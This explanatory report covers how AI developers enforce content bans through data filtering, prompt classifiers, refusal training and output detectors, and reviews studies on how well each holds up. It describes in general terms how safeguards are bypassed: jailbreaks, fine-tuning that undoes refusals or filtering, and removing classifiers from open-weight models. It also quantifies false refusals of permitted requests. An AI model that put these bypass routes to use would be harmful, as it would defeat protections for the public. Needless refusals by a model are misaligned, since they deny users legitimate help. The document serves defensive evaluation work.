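# Enforcing AI prohibitions in the training data, at the prompt, in the model and at the output

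## Where can a prohibition be enforced, and how is its strength measured?

AI developers forbid their models to produce certain content, such as help with biological weapons, working attacks on computer systems, pictures of copyrighted characters and sexual images of real people. A written policy does not change the model, so developers have four main technical safeguards to enforce these bans. Training-data filtering removes material before training begins, so the model never learns from it. A prompt classifier is a separate program that reads the user's request and can block it before the model answers. Refusal training is further training that teaches the model to decline certain requests. An output detector is a separate program that checks the model's text or images and can withhold them.

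These safeguards act at different times, which affects who can change them and what resources they need to do so. *Position* (2026), a paper on how the tools of AI safety could also serve censors, compares the stages at which someone can shape a model. Changing what the model learns in its initial training takes access to the whole training pipeline, very large computing resources and a high level of expertise. Run-time controls, which include prompt classifiers and output detectors, require only access to the running system and are easy to modify. A developer can therefore correct a faulty classifier while the model is in service, but fully correcting the effects of a faulty data filter means training again, because the filter has already affected the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

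Developers also rely on measures outside these four places. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, covers access control and evaluations before release. These measures determine who may use a model and whether it is released, but they do not distinguish permitted requests from forbidden ones.

### What makes an output forbidden

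Much of hazardous biology consists of facts that are dangerous in any wording and that a model has to learn from somewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review by an international group of experts, gives the example that training a model on virology papers might make it better able to assist with harmful work in biology. In principle, a filter can look for those papers in the training data.

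Hacking is a skill, and much of it grows out of ordinary competence at programming. Engineers who repair flaws in a program need the same ability to find them as intruders who exploit them. A developer who wanted to filter this skill out of the training data would therefore struggle to identify which documents to remove.

A picture of a copyrighted character is harmless in itself, but it can be prohibited because somebody owns the likeness. An identical picture is lawful if the owner drew or licensed it. Ownership can't be determined from the picture alone, and neither can consent. A sexual image of a real adult is abusive if the person did not consent, even if it is identical to one made with consent. Sexual images of children are forbidden regardless of consent, but a safeguard must still judge the person's age from the picture.

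### One request through a hosted system

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of an acquaintance and asks for a sexual picture of that person. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes the checks that a hosted system, one that runs on the developer's own servers, would apply to this request.

Data filtering takes place before any user makes a request. OpenAI uses safety classifiers to reduce harmful material in its training data, including sexual content involving minors. These filters must judge documents and pictures without knowing who will use them or why. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that this is difficult because whether an item is harmful depends on context. The report also lists high costs and filtering errors among the difficulties, which are greater because internet text is in many languages. It finds filtering more effective against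 broad domains of knowledge than against narrow behaviours.

A data filter also cannot remove what the user supplies. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, warns that people can get around data filtering by adding the missing knowledge while they use the model. They can also add it by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Here the user supplies the photograph, so the model need never have encountered the person in it.

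A language model first checks the user's request against OpenAI's policy and refuses it if it breaks the rules. OpenAI calls this step an "upstream refusal", but it works as a prompt classifier because it runs before the image model receives anything. A monitor, another model trained to reason about intent and policy, then examines the text together with the uploaded photograph. Both checks run before there is a generated image to judge, so they can miss innocent wording that leads to a forbidden picture or block a nurse's clinical question because it sounds alarming.

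Refusal training enforces a prohibition in the model that answers. That model can see the conversation, and no extra program has to run. The drawback is that the forbidden ability remains in the weights, and the model has only learned to decline requests for it.

A user cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a classifier around it. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) separates the two for a text model that OpenAI released in November 2026. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, tested versions of the model with different safeguards switched on. In one test, it requested help evading the screening that companies apply to synthetic DNA orders. With the full production safeguards, the system refused every request. With the biological classifiers switched off, the early version refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models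 had refused 100% under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

No one testing the complete product could have seen the weakness. The refusal rate is still a coarse measure, because in some cases the early version replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio judged that this help could also apply to dangerous sequences.

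The last check comes after the model has finished. In the image service, the monitor examines the picture before the user receives it. An output detector works on the actual result, so it does not matter how cleverly the user phrased the request. But it may lack context, such as the user's purpose. A passage on handling a pathogen can read the same in a safety manual and in a plan to do harm, and it is impossible to tell from a realistic nude alone whether it shows an actual person. An exchange classifier recovers some of this context by judging the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

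OpenAI tested all the layers together with prompts written to produce forbidden images. For GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to a forbidden picture that the user would have received. Among the sexual prompts, the shares were 10.4%, 89.1% and 0.52%. So the usual outcome was a harmless picture in most categories, but a block in the sexual category. The published figures do not show which layer did the blocking. They also come from automated grading of a fixed set of prompts, whereas a determined person would change tactics after each failure.

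### Closed and open weights

All of this assumes that the developer controls the machine the model runs on. Closed weights stay on the developer's servers, and users reach the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download open weights, run them on their own computer and alter them. The prompt classifier and the output detector are separate programs, so anyone who runs the model themselves can leave them out. The effects of refusal training remain in the downloaded weights, but fine-tuning can remove them.

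*Deep Ignorance*, a paper from EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, argues that refusal training and input filters can plausibly work only when people use the model exclusively through interfaces the developer monitors. That leaves data filtering as the most promising safeguard for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one has to supply the knowledge that was filtered out.

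Open models also make more work for honest users. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that most closed models come with some built-in safety mechanisms, such as input and output filters. Those who build a product on an open model have to find and fit such tools themselves, and the tools often do not work together.

Outsiders have little information for judging what the developers of open models have done. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) surveyed the technical reports that accompany such models and found that only three models (gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano and Phi-4) had even a paragraph describing data filtering. Some of those paragraphs dealt with later safety training instead.

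### What testers count

Comparing the four safeguards requires assessing their resistance to attack, the burden they impose, and the ways people can bypass them. Resistance is the effort it takes to defeat a safeguard directly. The burden includes computing, staff time and harm to legitimate use. A bypass avoids the safeguard altogether, as when somebody runs an open model without its output detector.

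A jailbreak is an input that gets a model or its filters to allow what they are meant to block, and a universal jailbreak works across a range of forbidden requests. Developers look for jailbreaks through red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to make a system break its rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one public effort that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. It adds that many current models resist most of the familiar techniques, but attackers keep finding new ones.

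Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that yield forbidden content. The rate depends on what counts as an attempt and on who judges success. One chart in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The chart shows how often an attacker succeeds within ten attempts. If a single attempt works 5% of the time, at least one of ten independent attempts will work about 40% of the time, so a developer could publish either figure for the same system.

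Measuring a safeguard also means counting its false refusals, the harmless requests or answers it blocks, because a system that refused everything would stop every attack. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator built into the GPT-4o model, reports both measures. In a test built from red-teamers' conversations, blocking at the prompt and the output kept 95.5% of results within policy, and the system accepted 94.1% of permitted requests. Adding refusals by the chat model raised the share within policy to 97.1% but lowered acceptance of permitted requests to 85.6%. This removed about a third of the remaining violations while more than doubling false refusals, from 5.9% to 14.4%.

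Ordinary requests would trip the safeguards less often than these did. But people now create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), so even one wrongful block per thousand would come to about four million a week.

### From a success rate to an amount of effort

An attack success rate is more useful when converted into the amount of work an attacker must do. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to do this for an experiment on removing pictures of children from training data, and the same arithmetic applies to other safeguards. They describe an attack as a game in which the attacker may first alter the model, then chooses a prompt, obtains one output, and wins if the output has the desired properties.

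If each attempt succeeds independently with probability r, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − r)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − r)^n. The measure of difficulty, Qα, is the smallest n for which this probability reaches a chosen level α. For α = 0.95 and r = 0.25, ten attempts give a 94.4% chance of success and eleven give 95.8%, so Qα is 11. For the same α and r = 0.01, Qα is 299.

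| Success per attempt (r) | Chance within 10 attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance | Time at 10 seconds per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 94% | 11 | 2 minutes |
| 0.05 | 40% | 59 | 10 minutes |
| 0.01 | 10% | 299 | 50 minutes |
| 0.001 | 1% | 2,995 | 8 hours |

The total effort is t₁ + t₂ × Qα, where t₁ is the time needed to adapt the model and t₂ is the time needed to produce and judge one output. For an attacker who only writes prompts, t₁ is zero. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer check whether the total exceeds a chosen period, such as 20 years. A 20-year standard is severe, because at ten seconds per attempt it allows about 63 million attempts, and r would have to stay below about one in 21 million.

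For closed weights, the developer wants Qα to be very large. For open weights, the adaptation time matters most, and ideally altering the model would take about as much effort as training one from scratch. At present it takes less than an hour on hardware that anyone can rent cheaply. Suppose that half an hour of fine-tuning raises r from 0.01 to 0.25. The attacker then reaches a 95% chance of success after about 32 minutes instead of 50, which is a modest gain. But the fine-tuning only has to be done once, and each further success then takes four attempts on average instead of a hundred. Attackers can sometimes fine-tune closed models too, because some companies sell this as a service.

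The formula's estimate is only as accurate as r, which describes a particular attacker using a particular method. The 1.09% from OpenAI's image test is an average over many different prompts, so an attacker won't necessarily need the 274 attempts that the formula gives for it. Some prompts may get through every time and most of them never, and a person who has found one that always works needs a single attempt. Repeated attempts on a hosted system can also lose an attacker their account, since OpenAI suspends some accounts when it detects a pattern of misuse. The attacker must then start again with a new one.

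Judging the output also takes time, and how much depends on the harm. Anyone can tell at a glance whether a picture shows the intended character or person, but a novice who obtains a laboratory procedure may have no way of knowing whether it is correct, so t₂ could run to weeks. Researchers also have trouble checking such outputs, because testing the real hazard would often be dangerous or illegal. In those cases they measure a harmless proxy and have to argue that the r they find for it also holds for the real hazard.

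## Does removing hazardous text keep a language model ignorant?

*Deep Ignorance* (August 2025, revised 2026) is the most thorough public test of training-data filtering on language models. EleutherAI carried it out with researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation. They studied biology, using a harmless proxy.

### A word search, then a classifier

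Training sets for language models run to hundreds of millions of documents, so the filter begins with a check that takes very little compute. EleutherAI had a language model list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on topics close to biological weapons. A program then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and stayed in the training set without further review.

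A word list can't separate a paper on enhancing a virus from a leaflet on washing hands, since both may mention pathogens and infection. A small classifier therefore checks the flagged documents. The researchers trained it on 198,184 examples, which included hazard-related papers and ordinary biology that experts had labelled, as well as general text. The classifier estimates how likely each document is to be about the unwanted topic, and the filter removes those that score above a set threshold. Because the word search clears most of the material, the classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

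The two stages can be combined in different ways. The "strong filter" skipped the classifier and discarded everything the word list flagged. This removed 8.42% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from a shorter final phase, which used more specialised and instructional text. The "weak filter" was identical in the main phase but used the classifier in the final one, where it removed only 4.96%. Both filters therefore relied on the word list alone in the main phase, which made up about nine-tenths of the training text. The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little, so their results show what a blunt filter can do, not how a model would turn out if the classifier had been used on the whole training set.

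### What the filtered models could still do

EleutherAI trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, or weights. Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the filtered models, EleutherAI repeated a little of the remaining text to keep the total the same. It stopped training once the models reached about 50% on a standard biology test, which left them weaker than other open models of their size.

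That test, WMDP-Bio, consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also prepared a version with 1,076 questions, in which testers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately. Because the model never sees the options side by side, it is much harder to score well by comparing them.

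The filtered models scored no better than chance on this second version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored well below the unfiltered model but kept some ability. Tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension showed no loss. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment at the AI company Anthropic that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filter reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, relative to random guessing, and preserved useful abilities.

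EleutherAI then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biology papers close to the forbidden topic, for up to 10,000 steps (updates of the weights) and 305 million tokens. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models lasted more than ten times as long as the best of these. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text did not restore the biology knowledge either, although it quickly undid a safeguard added after training. This matters because ordinary developers often fine-tune models for their own purposes and could remove such a safeguard by accident.

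In the university's announcement (University of Oxford, 2025), co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts. The paper is more cautious. It concedes that 10,000 training steps is not many, because anybody with the equipment and skill to run 100 could easily run several thousand. The researchers expected an attacker's main difficulty to be finding good training material. The makers of the WMDP tests and datasets spent over $200,000 on them, and those cover only harmless proxies. Genuinely hazardous material might be harder to assemble, but nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

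EleutherAI also tried teaching the models false biology. They had a language model rewrite the hazard-related papers with both subtle and glaring errors, then mixed the results into the final phase of training. This was not convincingly better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that even false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

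### Hazardous text supplied in the conversation

The Frontier Model Forum's warning about users who supply the missing knowledge themselves applies here, because filtering the training data doesn't stop a model from understanding new text. If a user pastes in a hazardous passage, or a search tool fetches one, the model can still use it to answer questions.

EleutherAI tested filtered and unfiltered models on 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. In the "closed-book" version the model saw only the question, and in the "open-book" version it also saw the summary containing the answer. The filtered models, like the unfiltered one, did well on the open-book version. The researchers argue that answering from a supplied text may add little, because a person who can find the right document can also read it. That is reasonable for looking up a single fact, but a more capable model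 might also explain a difficult paper or combine several of them, which the test did not cover.

They turned to circuit breaking, a form of further training for a finished model, to address this gap. The training keeps the model's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) as they were on a collection of harmless text. On a second collection, of hazardous text, it pushes the activations in a direction unrelated to their original one, which disrupts the processing needed for a useful answer. The model may then fail to give an answer even when the prompt contains it.

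Filtering and circuit breaking have different weaknesses, so they work well together. Filtered models with circuit breaking mostly failed the open-book questions that filtered models without it had answered. They also better resisted attacks that show the model a series of worked examples and attacks that tamper directly with its internal activations. Against fine-tuning alone, the combination was at best slightly stronger than filtering.

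However, every model failed when the researchers first fine-tuned it and then gave it the relevant text, whether it was protected by filtering, circuit breaking or both. The developer of a hosted system could prevent this combined attack by not allowing fine-tuning or by screening the fine-tuning data, but nobody can prevent it on a model with open weights.

A filtered model's ability to use supplied text can also be an advantage when the model is closed. A company could serve the same filtered model to everyone and connect it to a library of sensitive biology texts only for vetted researchers.

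### Filtering single tokens

When a long, useful article contains two sentences on a forbidden subject, a filter that works on whole documents must either drop the article, depriving the model of everything else in it, or keep it and let the model learn from those two sentences. Models can learn a surprising amount from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English web pages, picked up some basic French from French phrases scattered through them.

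In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token, and each error leads to a small correction of its weights. In one method, loss masking, the model still reads the forbidden tokens but receives no correction for its predictions of them. The text stays coherent, but the model may still learn something from the forbidden words as context for the others. The second method, removal, also withholds these corrections but replaces each forbidden token with a neutral placeholder. The model then never sees the word, but the text has gaps.

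Deciding which tokens to forbid requires context, because a word like "virus" can refer to an infection or to malicious software. Rathi and Radford labelled tokens with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which respond to recognisable topics. They selected 600 features that respond to medical content and marked the tokens that strongly activated at least two of them, along with neighbouring tokens that showed a weaker response. Running this over the whole training set would have taken too much computation, so they used a labelled sample to train a small classifier that reads the words on both sides of each token.

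The researchers tested the approach on medicine rather than weapons because the models they had the resources to train, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show measurable dangerous abilities. Even small models can learn some medicine. The aim was to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. Using models with 521 million parameters, the researchers varied the strictness of the token and document filters. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did.

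The main result is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for the largest model with token removal, against about 30-fold with document filtering. The slowdown is the amount of computing used to train the filtered model, divided by the amount an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well.

When developers increase a model's size and its training text together, as these researchers did, the computing grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A 30-fold slowdown therefore reduces a model with 1.8 billion parameters to the medical level of an unfiltered one with about 330 million. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to about 21 million parameters, which is smaller than any model in the main series, so the exact figure probably depends on extending the trend line beyond the measured points.

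Tests of medical knowledge gave similar results. Models trained on filtered data scored near chance on questions from two medical examinations. Token filtering made correct answers to everyday health questions at least ten times rarer, and one model's answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Performance fell slightly in biology but not in other subjects.

The slowdown measures how little medicine the model learns from the text that remains. It doesn't measure how hard an attack would be, because an attacker would fine-tune the model on medical text directly. Rathi and Radford tested this too, comparing filtering with unlearning, in which developers retrain a finished model to remove particular knowledge. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing a leading unlearning method. Undoing loss masking took 3 times as many, and undoing document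 filtering took 1.5 times as many. Token removal was about nine times as resistant as document filtering, which is a real improvement but far smaller than the 7,000-to-30 ratio between their slowdowns.

It is uncertain how well the method would work for weapons, for two reasons. First, it needs accurate labels. When the researchers flipped some labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could compensate with a stricter threshold, but that deletes more harmless text and requires a larger model to make up for the loss. Hazardous knowledge may also be harder to label than medicine, which has a distinctive vocabulary. Second, filtering helped more as models got larger within the range tested, but the researchers warn that this trend could reverse. A much more capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

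### Must a model know a danger to refuse it?

Developers usually want a filtered model to also refuse hazardous questions instead of inventing answers. Some argue that filtering makes this harder, because a model cannot reliably avoid what it doesn't recognise. The evidence comes mainly from toxic text (insults, slurs and hateful remarks).

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models of about one billion parameters on clean web text mixed with posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points. As the share rose, the models produced more toxic text, but simple classifiers that used the models' internal activations also became better at telling toxic text from harmless text.

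That made the behaviour easier to correct. The researchers shifted the models' activations away from the direction associated with toxicity during text generation. With this correction, models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan data produced less toxic text than models trained on none. The benefit did not hold at every share of 4chan data, and the researchers advise against one as high as 25%.

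The proposed explanation for the effect comes from a small artificial model. A network has to represent more concepts than it has separate directions to store them in, so some concepts overlap. A rare concept overlaps heavily with others, so suppressing it damages them too. In the artificial model, the overlap fell sharply as the concept became more common in the training data.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how texts about AI influence the behaviour of models trained on them, favours keeping toxic material in the data to make models behave more safely. It accepts that filtering technical topics can still be useful, and suggests that developers might combine selective filtering with extra examples of good conduct.

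Rathi and Radford found that token filtering had the opposite effect for medical knowledge. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The token-filtered model knew far less medicine than the unfiltered model, but it refused health questions twice as often, with no noticeable rise in refusals of ordinary questions.

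The type of filter made a large difference. The model with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model, while the model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The experiment therefore supports token removal in particular. Its document filter had a weakness similar to the one the toxicity researchers warned about, and *Deep Ignorance* also used a document filter. EleutherAI didn't train its models as chatbots, so its main experiments can't show whether they would have learned to refuse properly.

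Rathi and Radford suggest that their models learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Medical terms are unfamiliar to a model that has never trained on them, so it only needs to associate unfamiliarity with refusal. Toxic text lacks this signal because it consists largely of common words, and the offence lies in how the writer combines them. In a further test that fits this explanation, the filtered models could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered model, but did poorly at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could not rely on this kind of ignorance to make a model answer questions about one and refuse the other.

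EleutherAI proposes a broader distinction between knowledge and propensities. A model needs precise facts to give scientific help, and those facts come from a small part of the training data that a filter can remove. A model needs no special facts to be abusive or willing to go along with a harmful request, and it can pick up these tendencies from almost anywhere. To examine this, EleutherAI's researchers attacked models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data filtered for harmful content in general. Those models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered data.

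This distinction accounts for most of the results, but the experiments also measured different things. The 4chan study measured how well researchers could steer a model away from a behaviour, and the medical study measured how well a model learned to refuse. Nobody has run both tests on both kinds of material. On present evidence, a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject without knowing the subject, provided it can recognise it from the words. Hacking is a less promising case than medicine because it overlaps so heavily with ordinary programming.

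### Protein models and the price of recovery

Filtering faces a harder practical test in specialised biology models, because their developers usually release the weights. Protein language models train on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of words. Scientists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Because such predictions could also help someone design a more dangerous virus, some developers leave viral sequences out of the training data. They have sometimes cited this filtering as a reason it is acceptable to release the weights.

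In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* described filtering as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report the experiments behind that verdict in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models of an established open design, ESM-2, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned a filtered genome model and improved some of its abilities with viruses, but had no unfiltered version for comparison. Maiwald's team trained both versions, so they could tell when fine-tuning had fully restored a filtered model's abilities.

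The narrowest filter removed only the proteins of viruses that infect humans. The widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up only 4.8% of the entries. In the 3-billion-parameter model, this filter clearly made predictions about viral mutations less accurate but didn't change the accuracy of predictions about other proteins. The loss was greater in larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the unfiltered models became considerably better at judging viral mutations. The filtered models improved only 36% as much on those mutations, but 99% as much on non-viral proteins.

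Most of the loss, however, was in a single virus family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had predicted best. For several other families, filtering made no demonstrable difference to predictions about mutations. An average over all viruses can therefore hide that a filter barely affects predictions for a particular virus, either because the unfiltered model was also poor at them or because knowledge of other proteins carries over.

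Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored almost everything the models had lost. The most expensive case took Maiwald and colleagues 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end processor and cost $47 to $79. The smallest models had recovered by the researchers' first check. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a serious obstacle for much larger models, but the study gives no direct evidence on that.

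Much of the apparent conflict with the resistance that EleutherAI reported comes from what each team compared its result with. *Deep Ignorance* compared filtering with other safeguards for open models, and filtering did far better. The protein study judged its result by how much an attack would cost. By that standard, Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would also cost less than $100, if the attacker already had suitable text. The amounts of computing are similar too. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 305 million tokens takes about 13 billion billion operations. The largest protein model needed between 14 and 24 billion billion.

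A third study, Glarou and Jaggi's *DETER* (2026), gives much lower figures. They used medicine as their proxy and language models of up to about one billion parameters. They added active suppression to filtering by training the model, once every 50 steps, to get worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. They measured how many tokens of medical papers an attacker would need to make the model predict such papers as well as an unfiltered one.

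| Model and safeguard | What had to recover | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 6.9 billion parameters, document filtering | Answers to biology questions | up to 305 million | 0.06% |
| Protein model, 3 billion parameters, viral sequences removed | Prediction of viral sequences | about 0.8 to 1.3 billion | 0.2 to 0.4% |
| Language model, 1 billion parameters, document filtering | Prediction of medical papers | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
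| Language model, 1 billion parameters, token filtering | Prediction of medical papers | 0.23 million | 0.001% |
| Language model, 1 billion parameters, document filtering and suppression | Prediction of medical papers | 2.09 million | 0.01% |

Suppression made the filter about twenty times harder to undo, with only a small effect on general ability. But the starting point was only 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of one novel. The choice of measure probably explains much of the difference between this result and that of *Deep Ignorance*. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, long before it can answer questions about their content. The advantage of suppression also depended on the measure. After Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack well past the point of recovery, the suppressed model did no worse on medical questions than the one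 with token filtering.

The same issue may affect the comparison between proteins and text. The protein models were both trained and tested on viral sequences, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* models had to read scientific papers and then answer questions about them, which takes an extra step. The protein filter also had a weakness that the text filter did not. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it regained some of its ability with viral ones. Viral and non-viral proteins follow the same physical rules, whereas an encyclopedia article contains little about virology.

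The largest practical difference is how easy the missing data is to get. Anyone can download viral protein sequences from public databases, already in the form that a model needs, so the protein study left the cost of finding them out of its estimate. *Deep Ignorance* assumed the opposite for text, that good material on biological weapons is scarce and expensive to prepare. If that is right, the safety of a filtered language model would depend on how well other people guard the data, and the price of computing would be a poor measure of it. Maiwald and colleagues see some promise in controlling access to data, because their models showed little general skill with virus families that were missing from the training data.

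Some people who could afford the computing to fine-tune a filtered model would not know how, which also protects these models for now. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that this barrier is weakening, because AI systems that write and run programs can help with fine-tuning. It concludes that when the data are public and the weights are open, filtering slows or deters attackers but does not stop them outright.

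## Does removing images keep an image model from drawing what is forbidden?

An image model can often draw a forbidden subject by combining permitted ones, even after images of that subject are removed from its training data. Filtering hazardous text has some effect on a language model because the model cannot easily work out a missing fact about a virus from unrelated text.

### Combining subjects the model has only seen apart

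The image models in this section are diffusion models. During training, a network learns to remove artificial noise from captioned pictures. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the user's text. It learns from many captions how each word changes a picture, and can then apply several words at once. A model trained on pictures of corgis and pictures of birthday hats can draw a corgi in a birthday hat, even if no training picture shows one. Researchers call this ability composition. *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (2022) showed that it extends to combinations of objects, object relations and facial features that were absent from the training data.

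A model's ability to combine concepts can appear quite suddenly as the model improves. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) found, on artificial data, that success at a combination depends on the product of the model's success rates on the individual concepts. A model that draws each of two features correctly half the time gets both right in about a quarter of its pictures, but at 90% for each, it gets both right in 81%. The study also found that combinations of rare concepts take considerably more training to learn. A filter that makes a concept rare should therefore make the model worse at drawing combinations that include it, but may not prevent them.

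Removing every forbidden picture from the training data therefore does not remove the model's ability to make one. The most serious example is sexual imagery of children. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to combine the two without having seen any abuse imagery. A developer who relies on data filtering also has to remove at least one of these two kinds of pictures.

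Editing the data works much better against copying. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a test in which an early model received 50,000 captions from its own training data and reproduced the original picture in a few hundred cases. All of these pictures had near-duplicates in the dataset. OpenAI removed the near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the data, and trained a new model. The new model produced no copies in the same test.

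### Models trained without people or without nudity

In an early experiment, reported in *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) wanted to release a small image model publicly without making it useful for faking pictures of people. From several hundred million images, they removed those containing people, along with some violent images and hate symbols, and trained a 300-million-parameter model on the rest. When they red-teamed the model, it produced no recognisable human.

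The protection had gaps outside the model. When the researchers connected the filtered model to CLIP, a separate model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, some recognisable facial expressions and hateful images came back, because CLIP had learned from unfiltered data. CLIP did about as well with another public image model, so the release added little to what people could already do. Users could also still give the filtered model a picture with a person in it and have it fill in parts.

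Few developers would accept a model that cannot draw people, so later filters were narrower. Stability AI trained its open-weight model Stable Diffusion 2 on a collection of about five billion images after removing those that an automatic score rated most likely to be sexual. The retraining took 150,000 hours of processor time. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues ran the model on 4,703 benchmark prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 417 of the results, compared with 796 for the older Stable Diffusion 1.4. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) later found that version 2.1 also produced nudity.

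The fall from 796 to 417 is only a rough measure of what the filter did. "Exposed body parts" is a wider category than pornography, and version 2 also had a different text encoder, the part that turns the user's words into numbers. At that price, nobody trained an unfiltered version 2 for comparison. OpenAI did train filtered and unfiltered versions of GLIDE with identical settings, and reported that the filtered one generally produced less explicit material when asked for it, but it did not publish a rate.

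### How many children does a filter miss?

Creţu and colleagues presented the most complete test of image filtering so far at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. They asked whether removing images of children from the training data would stop a model from producing child abuse imagery. They left sexual content in place because "a person under 18" is much easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". They counted drawings and sculptures of children, and pictures showing only part of a child's body, as images of children because a model can learn from those too.

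The researchers first had to find the pictures that showed children, so they compared more than 20 automatic methods on two sets of hand-labelled pictures. Some methods estimated ages from faces, some asked a vision model whether the picture contained a child, and some looked for words in the caption or had a language model judge it. One set had 10,000 pictures from the dataset CC3M, all showing people. The other had 2,000 from LAION-Face, a collection of web pictures in which software had detected a face.

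| Method | Labelled pictures | Children found | Other pictures wrongly flagged | Left over from 10 million child pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best using captions only | CC3M | 58.8% | 5.9% | 4.1 million |
| Best using pictures only | CC3M | 87.9% | 10.9% | 1.2 million |
| Best using both | CC3M | 93.9% | 35.0% | 0.6 million |
| Best using both | LAION-Face | 92.4% | 13.3% | 0.8 million |
| Method actually used | LAION-Face | 87.3% | 18.1% | 1.3 million |

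A detector that finds 94% of the pictures of children in a training set still misses a great many, because training sets are so large. In a dataset with ten million such pictures, it would remove 9.4 million and leave 600,000. To leave only 1,000, it would have to find 99.99%.

The best detector also flagged about a third of the pictures of people that contained no child, so filtering with it would discard much harmless material. Detection was also slow. Checking two billion images one at a time would take between 10 and 476 years, depending on the method. Running many processors in parallel would shorten this, but they cost money. On LAION-Face, the researchers could not afford the most accurate method and used the cheaper one in the table's last row, which still took eight high-end processors nine days.

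### What the filtered models could still draw

Creţu's team then trained image models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of both datasets. CC3M supplied 2.3 million images and LAION-Face 34.3 million, and the filters removed about 27% of each. The researchers estimate that filtering cut the share of pictures of children from about 7% to 0.6% in CC3M, leaving some 9,800, and from 12% to 2% in LAION-Face, leaving about 519,000. The models in each filtered and unfiltered pair started with the same weights and were trained on the data in the same order, so any difference between them came from the filter.

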